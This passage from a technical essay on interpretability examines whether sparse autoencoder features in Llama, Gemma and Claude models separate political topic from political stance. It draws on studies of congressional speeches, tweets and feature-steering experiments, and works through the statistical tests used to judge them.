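| "unborn child" | The law should protect an unborn child after 12 weeks. | My sister was losing her unborn child, and the 12-week limit stopped her doctor from helping. |
| "undocumented workers" | Undocumented workers keep our farms running, so Congress should issue more visas. | Undocumented workers have pushed down wages here, so Congress should issue fewer visas. |

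A feature that fires on both texts in the same row follows the phrase or the topic. To find out which, the researcher replaces "unborn child" with "fetus" and "undocumented workers" with "foreign workers". A stance feature should stay active after the replacement and stop firing when the argument changes sides. Many features will probably respond to both the phrase and the argument, and the size of the change after each edit measures how much each contributes.

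### What party labels leave uncontrolled

Collections of speeches and posts labeled by author's party are far larger than any set a researcher can write by hand, but the parties differ in much more than their opinions.

Republican and Democratic speakers talk about different issues, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with politics. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites an example from the statistician Matt Taddy that language about national parks predicts a speaker's party in the United States because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. National parks are not an especially partisan issue. A national-parks feature would still help separate Republican from Democratic speeches, even if it fired equally on speeches for and against new parks.

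Parties also speak differently depending on whether they are in power. Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2014), in *Text to ideology or text to party status?*, trained classifiers on word counts from the Canadian House of Commons of 1997 to 2000, when the Liberal Party governed. On English speeches from question period, the classifier told Liberals from conservatives with 96.9 per cent accuracy, while always guessing "Liberal" would have been right 65.5 per cent of the time. The words that marked Liberals included "hon" and "member", which ministers use to address a questioner, and those that marked conservatives included "why".

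That looks more like a difference between answering questions and asking them than a difference in ideology. Hirst and colleagues tested this by training on one parliament and testing on another where the parties had swapped roles, with a Conservative government from 2006. Performance collapsed, and some words that had marked one party now marked the other. A feature for hostile questions would fail in the same way. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) partly addresses this problem with a dataset of speeches from 29 national and regional parliaments. The dataset supports two separate tasks, predicting left or right orientation and predicting membership of the government or the opposition. With both labels, a researcher can compare left-wing governments with left-wing oppositions.

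Wording changes over time as well. Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, fitted a statistical model to 614,613 speeches from 1981 to 2017. In each two-year session, the expected number of times that term $v$ occurs in speech $i$ is

$$\sum_k \theta_{ik}\,\beta_{kv}\,\exp(x_s\,\eta_{kv})$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is how much the speech is about topic $k$, $\beta_{kv}$ is how often a neutral speaker uses the term on that topic, and $x_s$ is the position of speaker $s$. The factor $\eta_{kv}$ determines how far the speaker's position raises or lowers the use of the term. A term can therefore mark a side on one topic and be neutral on another.

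The model receives no party labels, and its estimates show no notable gap between the parties' average positions before the 1990s. The gap then grew rapidly and peaked around 2010. A feature that separates the parties in speeches from 2010 may fail on speeches from 1985, even if it tracks something real. The model also gives each senator a single position for all topics in a session, so it cannot represent a senator who is on the left on trade and on the right on abortion.

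Votes are an imperfect substitute for party labels. Hirst and colleagues note that party discipline in Canada is so strong that predicting a member's vote amounts to predicting the member's party. Even where members vote freely, a "nay" can be ambiguous because the member may think the bill goes too far or not far enough, as Hofmarcher and colleagues point out. For this reason, the worked set offers a choice between two bills.

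### What an SAE finds in congressional speeches

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used SAE features to look for differences between groups of texts. They converted each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and trained a TopK SAE on the embeddings. They then selected the features that best predicted a label, such as the speaker's party, and had a language model describe each one. Each description is a hypothesis about how the groups differ.

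For the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, they trained on 114,000 excerpts and produced 20 hypotheses. On new excerpts, 15 of them were statistically significant, and all 20 together predicted party with an AUC of 0.70. The descriptions cover everything that a crossed test set is meant to keep apart:

- The phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which belongs to the register of Senate procedure, marked Republicans. The share of Republicans was 30 percentage points higher among excerpts with the phrase than among those without it.
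- Discussion of illegal immigration, a topic, also marked Republicans, by 15 points.
- Criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy, a stance, marked Democrats, by 44 points.
- Criticism of government policies or actions marked Democrats by 29 points. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers at the time, so this could reflect opposition status as much as ideology.

Movva and colleagues argue that their descriptions are easier to interpret than lists of phrases. An earlier study had found that the phrase "oil companies" is characteristic of Democrats, which doesn't reveal whether they were praising or attacking the companies. The SAE description is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". The labelling method may have helped capture this stance, because it contrasts the texts that activate a feature most strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and weakly activating texts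 are more likely to share the feature's topic than texts that don't activate it at all. But testing whether the feature itself separates the two sides would require speeches that defend oil companies.

### Correcting for topic in an existing corpus

The selection step in this method is a LASSO regression. Let $Z$ be a table of feature activations, with one row per text and one column per feature, and let $y$ be the party of each speaker. The regression finds the weights

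$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\; \ell(y, Z\beta) + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and the L1 penalty pushes most weights to zero. The features with the largest weights are selected. Nothing here discourages the choice of a topic feature when the parties talk about different topics.

Xu and colleagues propose two changes. Their interaction-lasso gives each feature an extra weight for each topic. If $C_p$ is a column with 1 for texts on topic $p$ and 0 for the rest, and $C$ contains all these columns, the prediction becomes

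$$Z\beta + C\delta + \sum_p (Z \odot C_p)\,\gamma_p$$

where $Z \odot C_p$ keeps the activations on texts about topic $p$ and sets all others to zero. The weights $\delta$ absorb differences in how often each party discusses a topic. The method ranks a feature by its largest weight in absolute terms, whether that is its general weight in $\beta$ or its weight for one topic in $\gamma_p$. In the terms of the four dictionaries, a general right-wing feature should have a large weight in $\beta$, and an "against abortion" feature should have one in $\gamma$ for abortion.

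Their other method, demeaned-reweighted-lasso, subtracts topic means before the regression. For text $i$ in topic group $g_i$,

$$\tilde z_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar z_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{g_i}}$$

where the bars denote averages within the group and $n_{g_i}$ is the number of texts in it. The weights $w_i$ stop common topics from dominating rare ones. Take a border feature that has an activation of 1 on every text about the border and 0 on all others. Its average is 1 within the border group and 0 elsewhere, so subtraction leaves zero on every text and the feature drops out. A feature that fires only on arguments for a stricter border survives, because it varies within the group.

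Interaction-lasso has trouble with rare topics. If 2 per cent of 114,000 excerpts are about abortion and a feature is active on 5 per cent of those, only 114 excerpts can be used to estimate the feature's abortion weight. The method also adds a column for each pair of feature and topic, so 4,096 features and 12 topics add 49,152 columns.

Subtracting the means doesn't work when a difference changes direction between topics. A feature that responds to calls for a ban would be associated with Republicans on abortion and Democrats on guns, and a regression with one weight per feature would average the two effects towards zero. A lasso regression with interaction terms can still find this feature.

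Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills, which they sorted into two artificial groups with known differences. In one experiment, they looked for differences within three social-policy topics and made those topics increasingly rare in one group. In another, the differences between the groups reversed in 2011. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match with the known differences. The last row comes from a language model that saw examples sorted by the true difference.

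| Method | Social policy 50% of one group | 35% | 20% | Differences reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LASSO | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.230 | 0.362 |
| Interaction-lasso | 0.280 | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.576 |
| Means subtracted, no reweighting | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Means subtracted and reweighted | 0.533 | 0.605 | 0.534 | 0.335 |
| Sorted examples | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.788 |

Each method did well where its assumptions held, but elsewhere it did no better than plain LASSO, within the noise. Interaction-lasso scored low even when social policy made up half of each group, so rarity is probably not the only reason. The known differences between the groups were subtopics, such as mental health in one and the drug industry in the other. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can find differences within a topic, but it does not test whether they can find opposed stances.

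The evaluation on real speeches does not test stance either. Xu and colleagues used the same congressional speeches as Movva and colleagues, but they corrected for whether a speech discussed policy or procedure, not for its issue. Plain LASSO and the reweighted method each produced ten hypotheses, eight of which matched. Two scholars of US politics rated the helpfulness of the remaining two from each method on a scale from 1 to 5. The reweighted method's pair averaged 3.25 and plain LASSO's averaged 2.75, a difference of only two points in total across four ratings per method. The scholars saw less value in breaking the results down by policy and procedure for the reweighted method's pair (1.50) than for plain LASSO's (2.50).

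One of the two new hypotheses was about border security, which is a topic, and the other was about statistics showing a strong economy. Three of the reweighted method's ten hypotheses still described Senate or House procedure. Subtracting group means removes the difference between procedural and policy speeches, but not differences between the parties within procedural speech, where the majority does more of the scheduling. Correcting for issue would likewise remove the national-parks problem but not differences in register and power.

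Both studies trained their SAEs on text embeddings, so their features describe how an embedding model represents the speeches and are not evidence about how a chat model such as Llama 3.1 8B separates topic from stance. To apply the same formulas to a chat model, a researcher could fill $Z$ with activations from an SAE trained on that model, averaged over the tokens of each speech, and then test the selected features on the crossed test set.

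## Which texts activate a feature

To score a feature on a crossed test set, a researcher first needs one number per text, such as the feature's mean or highest activation over the tokens. Averaging that number over all texts with the same issue and stance gives a small table. The means here are invented:

| | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Immigration | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
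| Both | 0.15 | 1.65 | 0.9 |

The abortion texts average 1.6, which is 0.70 above the overall mean of 0.9. This difference is the topic effect. The texts against average 1.65, so the stance effect is 0.75. If the two effects simply added up, texts against abortion would average 0.9 + 0.70 + 0.75 = 2.35. They average 3.0, and the remaining 0.65 is the interaction, the part of the activation that depends on the combination of issue and stance. For issue $t$ and stance $s$, the general form is

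$$\bar a_{ts} = \mu + \tau_t + \sigma_s + \iota_{ts}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\tau_t$ the topic effect, $\sigma_s$ the stance effect and $\iota_{ts}$ the interaction. With two issues and two stances, each effect has the same size in all four cells and only its sign changes.

A feature that fires in one cell only, with a mean of $h$ there, has three effects of exactly $h/4$. Near-equal effects like 0.70, 0.75 and 0.65 therefore indicate a feature for one side of one issue, here opposition to abortion. Other ideal features leave different patterns:

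| The feature fires on | Topic | Stance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides of abortion | $h/2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Texts against, on both issues | 0 | $h/2$ | 0 |
| Texts against abortion only | $h/4$ | $h/4$ | $h/4$ |
| Texts against abortion and texts for immigration | 0 | 0 | $h/2$ |

For the example feature, the two sides differ by 2.8 on abortion but only 0.2 on immigration. A researcher who looked only at the stance effect of 0.75 would miss this difference and conclude that the feature responds to opposition in general.

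The last row looks odd for abortion and immigration, but for abortion and guns it would describe a general right-wing feature, because the right opposes the higher limit on abortion and supports the higher limit on gun magazines. Coding the texts as left or right, instead of for or against, moves that feature's activation into the stance column, so the calculation is worth doing with both codings.

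The three effects are equal only when the set has two issues. In the worked set, which has four, a feature for one side of one issue has topic and interaction effects of $3h/8$ on that issue but a stance effect of only $h/8$, because the stance effect averages the difference between the sides over all four issues, and there is no difference on the other three.

Neutral texts help explain the low averages. If neutral abortion texts also average 0.2, the example feature fires only on arguments against abortion. If they average 1.6, it looks more like a topic feature that leans strongly toward anti-abortion texts.

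### How reliably a feature separates the sides

Means can hide how often a feature works. Suppose a feature has an activation of 30 on one anti-abortion text in ten, an activation of 2 on one pro-choice text in ten, and zero on the rest. Its means are still 3.0 and 0.2. The AUC within the issue shows the problem. With ties counting half, it is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_t = P(a_{\text{against}} > a_{\text{for}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(a_{\text{against}} = a_{\text{for}})$$

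Here the AUC is 0.505, hardly better than guessing, because in most pairs both texts have zero activation. The feature is still useful when it activates strongly, since every text with an activation above 2 is anti-abortion, but nine out of ten anti-abortion texts don't activate it.

Calculating the AUC within each issue matters most in an uncontrolled corpus. Suppose a feature fires on every text about the border, and 40 per cent of Republican texts and 10 per cent of Democratic ones are about the border. The feature separates the parties with an AUC of 0.65 over the whole corpus, but only 0.5 among texts about the border.

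The example feature fails if immigration is the issue held back for the final test. A threshold of 1.6, halfway between its two abortion means, would miss nearly all the texts against immigration, where its activation averages 0.3. Its AUC on immigration could still be well above 0.5 if the small gap between 0.1 and 0.3 is consistent, which would be some evidence of a weak general component.

Searching a whole dictionary calls for a stricter standard than testing one feature chosen in advance. In the earlier calculation with six texts per side, about 71 of 32,768 unrelated features passed by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual error rate of 5 per cent by the number of tests, which gives 0.0000015 for this dictionary. With $n$ texts per side, an unrelated feature separates the sides perfectly with probability

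$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

which is 0.0000028 for 11 texts per side and 0.0000007 for 12. Twelve is therefore the minimum, and even then only a feature that makes no mistakes can pass.

A more lenient approach accepts some false positives but limits their share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

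The researcher keeps the first $k$ features. With $q = 0.1$ and 200 features kept, about 20 or fewer should be false positives on average, if the tests are independent or related only in certain harmless ways.

SAE features are often correlated, so a feature for abortion clinics might seem to predict stance only because it tends to fire alongside a feature for pro-choice arguments. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes controlling false discoveries with Model-X knockoffs. This technique creates a synthetic "knockoff" of each feature, with the same correlations to the other features but no connection of its own to the label. The original feature counts only if it predicts the label clearly better than its knockoff does.

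### Party features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Nobody seems to have published this full analysis for political SAE features. Tam inspects individual features in the most detail, using an SAE on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 190,491 tweets from September 2016 to February 2023. Each tweet activates 64 of the 32,768 features, so the average feature is active on about 372 tweets.

Tam ranked the features by the size of their coefficients in the party probe on these sparse codes, then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each top-ranked feature. Five of the top ten had recognisable political content. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes the same five in somewhat different terms and notes that the inspection was interpretive, not automated.

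| Feature | Party split of top 30 tweets | *The Amplifying Mirror* | *The Neutral Mask* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9036 | 30 Republican | Attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy | Anti-Biden attack rhetoric |
| 19268 | 30 Democratic | Voting rights and democracy | Progressive legislative advocacy |
| 27699 | 30 Republican | A coherent theme, not named | Republican opposition framing |
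| 27872 | 29 Republican, 1 Democratic | A coherent theme, not named | Crime and inflation |
| 12677 | 28 Democratic, 2 Republican | A coherent theme, not named | Social justice advocacy on abortion and guns |
| 7612 | 16 to 14 | High-conflict rhetoric from both parties | Not among the five |

The two descriptions of feature 19268 imply different kinds of dictionary, because "voting rights" is a topic, on which Democrats may tweet more, while "progressive legislative advocacy" is a political stance that extends across issues. Thirty tweets supporting voting rights bills would fit both descriptions.

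Feature 9036 covers at least four issues and one party, as a party bundle or a general right-wing feature would. It could also be a feature for attacks on whoever is in power, the kind of confusion that Hirst and colleagues found in the Canadian parliament. The party split is some evidence against that, because Democrats spent most of 2017 to 2020 attacking the Trump administration, and a feature for attacks on any government should have some of their tweets in its top 30. Feature 9036 could still respond to the Biden administration as a subject. Tweets that defend Biden's policies on the IRS or energy would test this, but Tam does not report how strongly they activate the feature.

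Feature 7612 made the top ten despite an almost even party split, so a high rank does not by itself show that a feature leans toward one party. Tam attributes the feature's rank to the variance of its activation. Another possible reason is that a regression coefficient measures what a feature adds once all the others are in the model. A feature with no lean of its own can therefore get a large coefficient by offsetting errors in another feature's contribution.

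### What 30 out of 30 can show

The tweets that most activate a feature can all come from one party even if the feature tracks only topic, so unanimity alone doesn't show that a feature is partisan. Suppose a share $p$ of all tweets on an issue comes from Republicans, and a feature fires on that issue whatever the tweet says about it. Then the top 30 tweets are all Republican with probability $p^{30}$, which is 0.21 if Republicans write 95 per cent of the tweets on the issue and 0.74 if they write 99 per cent.

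Topic alone can produce the less extreme splits even more easily. If one party writes 95 per cent of the tweets on an issue, it has at least 29 of the top 30 tweets with probability 0.55 and at least 28 with probability 0.81.

Few issues as broad as abortion are likely to be this lopsided. At 90 per cent, the chance of a unanimous split drops to 0.04. But features are often narrower than issues. For instance, Republicans probably wrote nearly all the tweets about hiring new IRS agents.

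Even if a perfect feature for partisan side always had 30 out of 30, the unanimous result would raise its odds against a topic feature at 95 per cent by a factor of only 4.7, and against one at 99 per cent by a factor of 1.35. Tam also chose these features because they predict party, so the search was bound to favour lopsided topics if the dictionary contained any.

The calculation assumes that the 30 tweets are independent draws, which favours the stance reading. But members of Congress repeat themselves and copy their party's messages. If the 30 tweets amount to only ten independent ones, a topic that is 95 per cent one-sided produces a unanimous split with probability 0.60.

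The split also sorts texts by their author's party rather than by the position they express. Tam mentions that the Republican senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, and these tweets count as Republican text.

A better use of the same corpus would be to collect all tweets on one issue, label the stance of each, and compare the activations of the two sides. If Republican tweets about abortion activate feature 12677 as strongly as Democratic ones do, it is a topic feature, and its party split comes from which tweets happened to reach the top 30. The comparison should also include weaker activations, because 30 tweets are only 8 per cent of those that activate an average feature. A researcher could correct for issue and year with the methods of Xu and colleagues, who warn that these remove only the influences the researcher specifies.

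All five political features seem to cover several issues or a style of argument. None has a description like "against abortion". This is weak evidence that the dictionary lacks features that merge topic and stance, because ranking by party prediction probably favours features that are useful on many tweets. A feature for one side of one issue could rank much lower.

### The same features on 84 prompts

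Tam next looked at which texts other than the tweets activate the five features. *The Neutral Mask* uses 84 sentence openings on contested issues ("Abortion access in America should be"), history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. Tam ran them through the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is trained only to predict text, and the Instruct version, which is also trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

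In the base model, the five features fired only sporadically. Feature 9036 fired on "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which names a conservative think tank but contains no attack on Biden. Feature 12677 fired on six prompts. Three, about abortion, the American Civil Liberties Union and Planned Parenthood, match its description, but the other three were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

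Tam reports that the feature was weaker on the consumer prompts, so a label based on the 30 strongest tweets missed part of what activates it. The SAE itself may explain this activation. TopK selects the 64 largest values on every input, and a dictionary trained on congressional tweets may have few features related to breakfast, so a loosely related political feature can be selected. If so, the breakfast result is weak evidence about how the model represents politics, but a monitor built on this feature would still give false alarms.

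The prompt "Abortion access in America should be" has a topic but takes no explicit position, which suggests that feature 12677 responds to topic. However, the base model continued the sentence with "a right, not a privilege", a pro-choice argument. A feature active on the last word of a prompt may reflect what the model is about to write, so 12677 may be responding to stance instead.

In the Instruct model, all five features were zero on all 84 prompts. The two models activated different parts of the dictionary. Over the whole set, 706 features were active at least once in the base model and 244 in the Instruct model. On an average prompt, the two models shared 18 of their 64 active features.

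Tam concludes that the policy features are absent in the Instruct model. That is too strong if it means they cannot fire there, because Tam found them by running tweets through that model. They fire on opinionated tweets but not on open-ended prompts. A stance feature should behave this way when the prompt takes no position and the model gives arguments for and against, as the Instruct model did. A feature that tracks only the topic of abortion should have fired on the abortion prompt in both models.

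The zero activations are only weak evidence for a stance feature, though. TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero, so Tam's zeros include features that only just missed the cutoff. If the Instruct model's prompts ended with the fixed markers of a chat turn, the final token was always the same, which could by itself explain why so few features were active.

The next step is to give the Instruct model complete opinions on both sides of each issue. If feature 12677 fires on pro-choice paragraphs but not on anti-abortion ones, it depends on stance. Similar paragraphs about guns would show whether this holds beyond abortion.

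### Counting political features in Gemma and Llama

*When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025; revised June 2026) compares the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 two-choice questions designed to detect liberal views. Kabir sorted the questions into 12 topic categories with the help of a language model. He obtained feature activations from public SAEs with about 131,000 features each, at layer 20 of Gemma and layer 14 of Llama.

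Kabir selected features by comparing liberal with conservative answers to 874 of the questions. For each feature, the two measures are

$$\Delta a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar a_i^{\text{lib}} - \bar a_i^{\text{con}}\right), \qquad \Delta f = f^{\text{lib}} - f^{\text{con}}$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the feature's mean activation for question $i$ with the given answer, and $f$ is the share of the $N$ questions on which the feature is active. In Gemma, 334 features had a positive difference in activation and 368 in frequency. In Llama, the numbers were 167 and 157.

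This contrast controls for topic better than Tam's does, because both answers are to the same question. A feature that fires equally on both has a difference of zero. But averaging over all the questions does not distinguish general features from merged ones, and neither did the stance effect of 0.75 in the example. Almost 30 per cent of the questions are about social welfare and poverty, so a feature for the liberal position on welfare alone could easily pass. The threshold of zero is also very low, so a feature unrelated to politics can pass by chance.

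Kabir reports a larger headline figure, about 7.3 times as many political features in Gemma as in Llama. It comes from a different count, the average number of features active per statement across the 126 remaining statements. In total, 18,458 different features were active at least once in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama.

That count includes any feature that fires on the statement, other than on the special token at the start, even if the feature responds to grammar or punctuation rather than politics. Among the features that Kabir selected by comparing answers, Gemma's advantage is 2.0-fold in activation and 2.3-fold in frequency.

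Kabir argues that the comparison is largely fair because the two SAEs are the same size and were trained on similar text. However, the number of features active at once depends on how each SAE enforces sparsity, not on its size, and the two SAEs come from different projects. The Llama SAE was also trained on the base model, while Kabir tested the instruction-tuned one. Counting active features on 126 statements about cooking would show how much of the 7.3-fold difference is related to politics.

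### Guessing the category from the descriptions

To check what the selected features represent, Kabir gave their Neuronpedia descriptions to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, and had it predict which of the 12 categories a statement belonged to. It did well for Gemma on several categories, including abortion rights and climate, but failed almost completely for Llama. In 69 per cent of cases for Llama and 39 per cent for Gemma, it answered with high confidence that no category fitted.

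The prompt also showed the evaluator the statement itself, with an instruction to rely only on the descriptions. Seeing the statement could have inflated the scores, although the failures with Llama suggest that the evaluator mostly followed this instruction.

This test measures topic. "Abortion should be legal" and "Abortion should be illegal" both belong to the abortion rights category, so an evaluator could score 100 per cent with descriptions that contain no information about stance. Even the category called "Political & Ideological Stances" does not distinguish between sides. A second test, in which the evaluator rated how well the descriptions fit a single theme, has the same limitation.

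A small change would turn the guessing task into a test of stance. The evaluator would guess whether an answer to a question was liberal or conservative from descriptions of the features active on it, without seeing the answer itself. If the descriptions identified only the topic, the evaluator would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The features in Kabir's results were selected for responding more to liberal answers, yet their descriptions were often good enough to identify the topic. Features that combine topic and stance but have labels that mention only the topic would produce this result, but so would topic features that passed the low threshold by chance.

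Work on neurons, the model's own units, offers a better way to tell general stance from issue-specific stance. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model on one topic, finds the neurons whose activations differ most between the two, and repeats this for other topics. It classifies neurons that stand out on every topic as general political neurons and those that stand out on only one as topic-specific.

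The same procedure would work on SAE features if one SAE could reconstruct both versions of the model well. General features would correspond to a stance effect, and topic-specific features would correspond to an interaction between topic and stance. A party bundle would need a third category.

### Arguments or trigger words

A feature can pass a test of stance by responding to a few words that one side prefers. The most thorough tests for this problem were run on reasoning features, but the method is easy to apply to political ones.

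In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were more active on worked solutions to problems than on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. A feature for reasoning should barely activate just because a word like "wait" or "therefore" has been added.

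Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features reacted to the inserted words. That range includes shifts as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations covering their three main models, between 23 and 66 per cent of the features shifted by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

They then examined 248 features that had not reacted. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature responded to and wrote possible counterexamples to the idea that it tracked reasoning. Some texts contained no reasoning and counted if they produced at least half of the feature's highest activation on the original solutions. Others paraphrased real reasoning and counted if the activation was no more than a twentieth of that maximum. The process produced both kinds of counterexample for every feature, and none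 of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature. The test is demanding, because a feature that tracked reasoning fairly well but imperfectly would also fail.

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours trigger words. In their simplified model, an activation contains a fixed cue of strength $a$ in one direction and a varied part of strength $b$ spread over $n$ other directions, for the many ways to express the same reasoning. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda$, the expected squared activation that survives from the varied part is at most

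$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the cue keeps 64 per cent of its squared strength. The varied part keeps at most 48 per cent if spread over 25 directions and at most 5 per cent if spread over 100. Each of its components is then too small to justify the penalty, as a weak stance was in the earlier derivation.

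Opposition to abortion could fit this model. The word "unborn" is a fixed cue, but people can phrase the argument itself in many ways. We don't know whether a language model spreads stance over that many directions, and stance may well be simpler than reasoning.

Adapting the test to politics requires inserting the words into different texts. Inserting "unborn" into a recipe introduces the topic of pregnancy, so even a good topic feature should react. Inserting it into a pro-choice argument keeps the topic and stance fixed. If the activation then rises as much as it does when the whole argument switches sides, the feature responds to the word rather than the stance. The earlier test checks the opposite case by replacing "unborn child" with "fetus".

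*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares kinds of SAE with a similar pair of tests. One measures how often a feature still detects reasoning after the researchers remove the telltale words, and the other measures how often it stays inactive when those words appear without the reasoning. For backtracking, where a writer drops one line of thought and tries another, an SAE trained on averages over chunks of text still detected 66 per cent of passages without words like "wait", while two SAEs that work token by token detected less than 5 per cent.

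If political stance resembles backtracking in this respect, a token-level SAE could miss an argument against abortion that avoids the usual vocabulary. All the texts in the worked set avoid that vocabulary.

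## What steering a feature changes in the model's answers

Steering adds a feature's decoder direction $d_i$ to the activations whether or not the text activates the feature. A feature that stays at zero on the plainly worded bills of the worked set can therefore still change how a model answers questions about them, so steering needs its own test. The researcher can easily adapt the worked set by showing the model Bill A and Bill B, asking which one senators should pass, and adding $\alpha\,d_i$ to the activations while the model answers.

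### Scoring topic, stance and fluency separately

For a feature labelled "anti-abortion", the questions about abortion measure steering's effect on the feature's own issue, and the questions about immigration, guns and surveillance measure its effect on other political issues. Requests for a soup recipe or help with a flat tyre show how steering affects non-political text.

Steering a feature might make the model mention abortion in a soup recipe, which is topic drift, or change which bill it recommends, which is a change of stance. It might also make the text repetitive or incoherent. A single score for "sounds anti-abortion" would not separate these effects, since a recipe that repeats the word "unborn" would score high without expressing an opinion. It is better to measure topic drift as the share of answers to unrelated questions that mention abortion, and to measure stance only on readable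 answers.

Stance is easiest to measure from the probabilities the model gives to the two possible answers, as Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, do when they steer along one pair of opposites, such as soft and hard, while the model rates words on another, such as good and bad. For the bills, the score on one question is

$$L(\alpha) = \log P_\alpha(\text{lower limit}) - \log P_\alpha(\text{higher limit})$$

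where $P_\alpha$ is the probability of recommending that bill at steering strength $\alpha$. After averaging over the questions on an issue, the researcher can split the effect of steering into two parts:

$$\frac{L(\alpha)-L(-\alpha)}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{L(\alpha)+L(-\alpha)}{2}-L(0)$$

The effect of steering a feature can be split into two parts. One part reverses when the steering reverses, as a change of stance should. The other occurs whichever way the feature is steered, such as damage that moves every answer towards guessing. The split is imperfect for features that combine topic and stance. Subtracting an "against abortion" feature removes the topic along with the stance, so it may not have the opposite effect to adding the feature.

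The bill with the lower limit must be Bill A in half of the questions. Otherwise, a steered model that always answers "A" will seem to prefer one policy. A factual question in the same format, "Which bill sets the lower limit?", tests whether the model can still tell the bills apart. An even split on which bill to pass shows that the model has no preference only if it answers the factual question correctly, because a model that can't tell the bills apart could also split evenly by guessing.

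Some models will refuse to choose, so studies need to count refusals separately. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steers Llama 3.1 8B through 256 of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It reports irrelevant and refused answers separately from the model's political position, which it averages over 11 paraphrases of the prompt.

The right strength differs between models and features, so the test should sweep $\alpha$ from values too small to have an effect up to values that break the text. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, set the strength separately for each model. They also check whether the steered text mostly activates features weakly related to the target, which helps them distinguish successful steering from steering that is too weak or so strong that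 the output collapses.

Finally, the researcher repeats everything with random directions of the same length, because a push of that size may change some answers whatever its direction. If the feature's effect exceeds those of all 50 random directions, the chance that another random direction would do the same is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. With only five random directions, the chance is 1 in 6.

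### Abortion and immigration in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's October 2024 study was the first direct test of this kind, although it lacked some of these controls. The researchers steered 29 features from their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from -20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy held up fairly well between -5 and 5 for all 29 features but fell steeply outside that range, so the political results come from within that range.

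The table shows how Claude's choices changed as the steering strength rose from -5 to 5. The figures are percentage points, since Anthropic describes the left-wing feature's effect on immigration both as a fall of 25 per cent and as a fall from 25 per cent to nearly zero.

| Feature | Anti-abortion choices | Anti-immigration choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing politics | -47 | -25 |
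| Political neutrality | +18 (from 32% to 50%) | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | — | 3.9 |

Steering the pro-life feature moved Claude's answers about immigration more than five times as far as steering the feature about immigrants taking jobs, although the pro-life feature did not appear to fire on text about immigration. Its effect on Claude's answers was more like that of a feature for the political right in general, though on a crossed test set it would probably look like a feature for one side of one issue.

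By the study's own numbers, the left-wing, neutrality and discrimination-awareness features all had larger effects on immigration than the pro-life feature, although one caption lists the pro-life feature's effect as the largest. The discrimination-awareness feature lowered anti-immigration choices by 25 points.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of this. Anthropic drew ten answers per question and warns that this makes the results noisy. The percentages in the appendix are all multiples of 0.05, which would fit 200 questions with ten answers each. If so, the standard error from sampling is at most 1.4 points for a difference between two percentages near 25. The immigration feature's 3.9-point difference would then be small but probably real, and the 21.6-point difference would be far larger than noise could explain. A different set of questions could still give different numbers.

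Anthropic warns that its feature labels may describe only a topic, which would make the weak result for the immigration feature less surprising. For example, strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias raised Claude's gender bias score by 10 per cent on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, and its age bias score by 13 per cent. Someone who thought the label described an attitude would have expected less gender bias.

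If the immigration feature also fires on people who deny that immigrants take jobs, steering with it may make Claude think of jobs without pushing its answers toward either side. It is also possible that few of the questions were about jobs.

### Why an abortion feature might move immigration answers

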